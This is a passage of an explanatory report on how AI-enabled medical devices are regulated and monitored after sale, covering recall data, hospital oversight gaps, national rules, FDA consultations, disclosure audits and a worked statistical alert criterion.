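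Lee and colleagues counted 182 recall events among AI-enabled devices and found that 43.4% came within a year of clearance, about double the rate reported for all 510(k) devices. Part of that difference may arise because many AI-enabled devices are too new to have had a late recall. But Lee and colleagues also ran a survival analysis, which allows for different lengths of follow-up. They estimated that manufacturers recall 3.4% of devices within one year and 8.2% within five, so about two-fifths of the five-year total comes in the first year. Faults that appear this early are more likely to be ones that better testing before sale would have caught than the result of slow drift.

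### Checks by hospitals

A model can also perform badly at one hospital without being recalled. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite the Epic Sepsis Model, a program used in more than half of US hospitals to warn of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients. A hospital can discover such a problem only if it compares the program's alerts with its own patients' outcomes.

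Many hospitals do not seem to make such comparisons. In *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on how hospitals govern AI, focusing on the United States. They cite survey findings that 47.4% of hospitals did not assess accuracy and 51.4% did not assess bias. They also cite a figure of 44% for hospitals that checked for bias locally. The review covers hospital AI broadly, including general predictive tools, so these numbers are not specific to authorised medical devices.

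GMLP covers how manufacturers develop and maintain their products, so a hospital that checks nothing does not violate it. But this makes principle 10 harder to carry out, because manufacturers may depend on hospitals for monitoring data. If about half of hospitals never measure accuracy, those hospitals have no accuracy results to share.

### Opinion in the UK and among patient groups

In September 2025 the MHRA created the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare to give it independent advice. The Commission's call for evidence drew 761 responses, and 73% of respondents disagreed that current regulation is sufficient.

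That is a large majority, but the respondents chose to take part and may well be more dissatisfied than clinicians or patients in general. They were also judging the whole regulatory framework, not GMLP in particular. "Not sufficient" could mean different things to different respondents. A patient might want tougher checks, while a company might want clearer rules or faster decisions. The Commission also heard that too much regulation could delay useful products, and it did not see tighter regulation as the central issue.

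The Commission held roundtables with professional bodies and industry, and the charity coalition National Voices ran focus groups to include under-represented perspectives. Patients and health professionals were among those who thought existing regulation is poorly suited to AI, because a system's behaviour can vary between settings or change over time. Both groups were more comfortable with AI for administrative work than with AI that influences diagnosis or treatment. People's confidence depended on human oversight and evidence that a product works in real use. Many were unsure who would be liable if something went wrong.

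Most of this concerns what happens once a device is in use, where GMLP offers the least help. The National Health Council, an American umbrella body for patient organisations, has similarly argued to the FDA that any flexibility meant to speed up the use of AI must come with "strong" requirements for monitoring after sale. Like the UK respondents, it was commenting on the regulation of AI-enabled devices as a whole, whereas ISPE and MITA had criticised the wording of GMLP itself.

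## Ways to make the principles enforceable and checkable

Enforcing N88 would take both precise criteria and legal force. If a government made the current text compulsory, inspectors still could not tell from the wording how much monitoring was enough. Even a precise criterion would need legal force behind it. Without that, a manufacturer could promise to investigate whenever its device missed more than 15 cases in 100, then do nothing when it missed 30, and a regulator could not act on the broken promise alone.

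Giving the principles legal force is a separate job from rewriting them as auditable criteria. A legislature or regulator can make the principles binding, but clinicians and statisticians are needed to work out how many missed cases are too many. National authorities have so far made more progress on legal force than on auditable criteria.

### What national rules can compel

In 2022, Saudi Arabia's Food and Drug Authority issued MDS-G010, guidance specifically for AI-based medical devices. The authority expects manufacturers to show that the device's output has an accepted link to the medical condition, that the software works correctly, and that the device performs as intended in patients. Commentators disagree about whether the guidance is binding. One view in 2022 was that the Saudi authority was the only regulator to have published enforceable requirements for machine learning in medical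 devices, but MDS-G010 itself contains no sanctions.

MDS-G010 is probably binding only in part. Saudi law requires marketing authorisation and penalises firms that break the device rules, so the passages that restate the law have force and the rest probably do not. The difference may matter little to a manufacturer, because the authority that issued MDS-G010 also decides whether it can sell its device. But MDS-G010 has some of the vagueness that ISPE found in the IMDRF's draft. It mentions the "digital health system" once without defining it, and never defines "user".

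Health Canada helped write the 2021 principles, and in its 2025 pre-market guidance on machine learning devices it expects manufacturers to apply GMLP and address it in their applications. The guidance is not law, but Health Canada can refuse a licence or attach conditions to one, so reviewers have some leverage if they find a manufacturer's account unconvincing. However, applicants describe their own practice, and the principles contain no measure for judging it, so a well-written description might be enough to satisfy a reviewer.

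The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on submissions for AI devices covers many of the same topics as GMLP, though it is not compulsory in itself. According to the American College of Radiology's summary, the guidance recommends managing risk throughout the product's life, lists the documents FDA reviewers need, and gives advice on transparency and bias.

The pre-approved change plan, which grew out of the FDA's 2019 proposal, comes closest among American regulatory tools to setting enforceable criteria. For each planned change, the manufacturer proposes a test and the results required to pass. Once the FDA authorises the plan, it can hold the manufacturer to those criteria.

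*FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Covington, dates the first such plans to as early as 2020, before Congress had authorised them or the FDA had published guidance on them. A regulator can evidently make some progress by agreeing terms with one manufacturer at a time. But the plans cover only changes that a manufacturer makes on purpose. Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA's quality rule likewise requires a manufacturer to verify a released device again when its design changes, whereas performance can drift without a design change. A locked program for reading chest X-rays could therefore get worse for years without triggering either the plans or the quality rule.

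The EU's AI Act has the most legal force on paper. It classes AI in many medical devices as high-risk, which brings duties on data, risk management, human oversight and monitoring after sale. Companies that breach these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large firm. But the Act's wording is similar to N88's. Datasets must be "sufficiently representative", and a system must achieve "an appropriate level" of accuracy. The EU is relying on technical standards to fill in the detail, because large fines do little to settle what counts as a breach.

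Manufacturers also have longer to prepare. The EU postponed the high-risk duties in an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties will now apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, and from 2 December 2027 to other high-risk AI. The EU's medical device regulation applies in the meantime.

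The UK has announced the most ambitious plans. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which advises the government, called for monitoring throughout a product's life and for stronger enforcement powers in its *Recommendations for a future regulatory framework* (10 September 2026). The government accepted all 44 recommendations in October.

The MHRA can already publish guidance on how to monitor a device, but the recommendations on enforcement need legislation even once accepted, because the MHRA cannot give itself new powers to punish manufacturers or demand their records. A duty on hospitals to share patients' outcomes with manufacturers would probably need new law too, because device law mostly regulates manufacturers. The Commission's remit included how healthcare organisations govern AI, so its framework could apply to hospitals in a way that GMLP does not.

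### The FDA's questions about monitoring generative AI

The United States is at an earlier stage. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, inviting comments on devices that produce text, images or other content. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and the FDA left open whether it has the legal authority to do what the paper describes. Lenz thinks the ideas for controlling devices after sale may require new powers, while those for testing before sale seem to fit existing processes. Covington warns that formal policy could be months or years away.

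Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes three ways the FDA suggests monitoring a device. A manufacturer could periodically repeat the premarket benchmark tests, have clinicians review a sample of real outputs, or track performance for signs of drift. The FDA also asks who should do the monitoring and how a manufacturer would notice that another company had changed the general-purpose model its product uses.

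Repeating a benchmark should reveal that a supplier has changed the model, but not that the patients have changed, because a locked model gives the same answers to the same test questions however poorly it performs on the ward. Only evidence from real use can reveal a change in the patients, so the clinicians' review matters more for much of what principle 10 covers.

Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) argues strongly that the FDA should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device in return for better monitoring later. Its reason is that a study before sale tests one version of a device on one group of patients, while monitoring can find failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics sells regulatory services to device makers and stresses how much the exchange would save them, but its point about what each kind of evidence can detect is sound.

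The exchange only works if the monitoring happens and somebody acts on the results. In April 2026 the FDA refused to exempt certain radiology AI from review before sale, partly because of the limitations of post-market monitoring, according to *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* in Becker's Hospital Review. Lenz adds that the FDA has offered similar exchanges for other devices but has been reluctant to make them in practice.

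There were more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Groups representing doctors and hospitals wanted developers to be responsible for safety and performance (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). They argued that a tool's makers are best equipped to evaluate it.

In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, asked for "clear, objective criteria" and worked examples for judging a device's risk. Without them, it argued, manufacturers might describe similar devices differently and reviewers would have no common standard. It also asked the FDA to develop evaluation standards with industry and to avoid abrupt lines between categories. Avoiding abrupt lines partly conflicts with using objective criteria, since any such criterion will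 put some nearly identical devices in different categories. The FDA could soften this by making the duties for adjacent categories similar.

An earlier FDA request, in September 2025, asked about monitoring AI devices in general, including what should trigger a reassessment, according to Crowell & Moring. Healthcare Dive reported that the comments divided in much the same way. The device makers' association AdvaMed opposed "duplicative or prescriptive" new requirements, the American Hospital Association wanted the FDA to require manufacturers to do the monitoring, and patients wanted to know when a model had been updated. Any attempt to make GMLP's principle 10 binding would meet the same disagreement over who should do the monitoring, although neither consultation was specifically about GMLP.

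### Scoring what manufacturers disclose

Researchers have tried auditing medical AI against a fixed list of questions. In *Piloting a Survey-Based Assessment of Transparency and Trustworthiness*, Fehr, Jaramillo-Gutierrez and colleagues (2022) gave companies a questionnaire covering a tool's purpose, data, testing, ethics and limits. Two assessors scored 67 of the answers, giving 1 point for full information, 0.5 for partial information and 0 for none. Two tools that analyze X-rays, one to check the position of breathing and stomach tubes and the other to look for cancer, each scored 67%. A third, which looks for cancer in tissue samples, scored 59%.

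The assessors also rated 42 of the answers for trustworthiness, based on whether each met a requirement drawn from ethical guidelines. The X-ray cancer tool scored 64%, the tube checker 52% and the tissue tool 49%. The tube checker's developer was able to share its source code, but the questions about the model's technology counted only towards transparency.

Six developers volunteered for this small trial, and the assessors could use three of their responses. Only one of the three tools described in those responses was on sale. For each tool, an employee who had worked on it supplied the answers. The assessors could ask follow-up questions but could not inspect the companies' records.

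A more basic problem for enforcement is that the scoring gave a company zero whether it refused to answer, did not know, or admitted that it had not done the test. A regulator would want to treat those cases very differently. The questions also carry equal weight, so a company loses no more points for failing to test the model on outside data than for leaving out when the training data were collected.

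*A trustworthy AI reality-check* later used a 55-question version on 14 radiology products on sale in Europe. It scored them only on publicly available information, and scores ranged from 6.4% to 60.9%, with a median of 29.1%. Ten products had public performance results, and five had comparisons between demographic groups. None had public documentation of monitoring for bias.

The lower scores do not necessarily mean that these products were worse than the ones in the pilot, because the questions differed and nobody interviewed the companies. The assessors also excluded papers without an author from the company, so even a good independent study could not raise a product's score. The three lowest-scoring products had no eligible publications.

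A disclosure score can show whether a particular fact is available and which facts companies tend to withhold, but not whether the facts are true or the device is safe. A manufacturer that published every detail of a device with a sensitivity of 60% could score close to 100%, while an excellent device would score badly if its maker disclosed little. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* acknowledges that transparency makes bias easier to find but does not ensure unbiased algorithms.

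Fehr and colleagues found that companies often withheld details for business reasons, and suggested that audits may need new ways to protect trade secrets. Manufacturers already show regulators confidential files, so an inspector, or an auditor working under the same confidentiality rules, could answer the same questions from the records instead of asking an employee.

No established scheme seems to certify devices against the ten principles. In a related step, the American College of Radiology approved its first practice parameter for imaging AI in May 2026 (The Cancer Letter, *American College of Radiology approves first ever Practice Parameter*, 2026). A professional college can influence how radiologists use a product, but it cannot order the manufacturer to fix it.

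### An illustrative criterion for principle 10

Principle 10 could be much more specific. Here is an invented version for a device whose sensitivity was 90% in testing before sale: "Every quarter, the manufacturer calculates sensitivity in confirmed cases and opens an investigation if the result is more than 1.96 standard errors below 90%." With n confirmed cases, the alert line is

0.90 − 1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10 ÷ n)

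If the device's true sensitivity has fallen to 80%, observed results will vary around 80% with a standard error of √(0.80 × 0.20 ÷ n). The normal approximation gives the following chances that an observed result will land below the line and trigger an alert.

| Step | 100 confirmed cases | 25 confirmed cases |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error at 90% | 3 points | 6 points |
| Alert line | 84.1% | 78.2% |
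| Standard error at 80% | 4 points | 8 points |
| Alert line relative to 80% | 1.03 standard errors above | 0.22 standard errors below |
| Chance of an alert | about 85% | about 41% |

With 25 cases, the rule would miss this decline more often than catch it, even though the device now misses twice as many sick patients as before. An exact calculation changes the chances of catching it only slightly, to 87% with 100 cases and 38% with 25. If 5% of patients have the disease, finding 100 cases a quarter requires following up about 2,000 people. A small hospital may never see that many, and pooling results from several hospitals could hide a failure at one of them.

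More frequent checks also raise the chance of a false alarm. Under the same approximation, a device that is still at 90% has a 2.5% chance of triggering an alert at each check, so the chance of at least one false alarm over five years of quarterly checks is about 40%. That is tolerable if an alert leads to an investigation, but much less so if it automatically takes the device off the market.

An auditor would also need to know how the hospital found its confirmed cases. Suppose the device flags 80 of 100 sick patients. The hospital confirms all 80 but finds only 10 of the 20 it missed, because nobody had a reason to look for the others. The observed sensitivity is 80 out of 90, or 89%, rather than the true 80%, and no alert occurs. To avoid this, the hospital has to check a sample of the patients the device cleared, and the auditor needs access to those results as well as the manufacturer's.

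Somebody has to be responsible for each part. The manufacturer is the natural choice to do the calculation, since it can combine data from many customers, but only hospitals can supply the outcomes. The American College of Radiology, in its comments to the FDA, stressed local acceptance testing and continuous monitoring, which would give hospitals a larger role than their own association wants. A rule could allow hospitals to use a high-risk device only if they supply outcome data, though they would need the staff to do it.

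The criterion also needs a consequence. A manufacturer might have 30 days to investigate an alert and report the cause, and it would have to warn users if it could not rule out a real decline. The regulator could restrict sales if the manufacturer missed the deadline. The 30-day figure is invented, like the rest of the example, but without some deadline a manufacturer could investigate indefinitely.

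### Cost, box-ticking and rules that age

Following up thousands of patients costs money. The American Hospital Association told the FDA that monitoring should not be "overly burdensome and resource-intensive", as 24x7 reported, and that some rural hospitals may lack the staff for it. The sensible response is to require the most follow-up where a missed case does the most harm, and to let small hospitals contribute to a shared sample. This would reduce the cost, but someone would still have to decide who pays the rest.

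AdvaMed's complaint about duplication is weaker. If a manufacturer's quality system already provides robust monitoring, as AdvaMed maintains, writing down an alert line should add little work. If it would add a lot, the existing system probably didn't meet the criterion. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association argued that locked models may not need post-market monitoring at all, but this overlooks drift.

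Critics of detailed rules also worry that manufacturers would work to the checklist instead of making better devices. A company could raise its disclosure score, for instance, by publishing more without improving its devices. A criterion based on patients' results is harder to satisfy with paperwork, but manufacturers could still game it, for example by resetting the baseline after every update or looking less hard for missed cases. An auditor would have to check for both, and the rule should fix the baseline and the sampling method in advance.

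The most serious objection is that fixed rules can become outdated. CTA, a technology trade group, warned the FDA that rules built for physical devices could force generative AI into "static, deterministic molds" and hold back rapid safety updates. The criterion above would be useless for a program that writes free-text advice, because such a program has no single sensitivity to measure. Clinicians would have to grade a sample of its answers instead. Even a well-established standard can remain in law after it becomes outdated, as the 2016 edition of ISO 13485 could in the United States.

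Regulators can avoid most of this by fixing only the procedure in law, as they could for tests before sale. The manufacturer would propose the baseline and alert line for each device and the regulator would approve them, much as change plans already work. The two could then agree to change a number without changing the law. But each regulator would need enough statisticians to notice when a manufacturer had proposed an alert line that its device was almost certain to clear.
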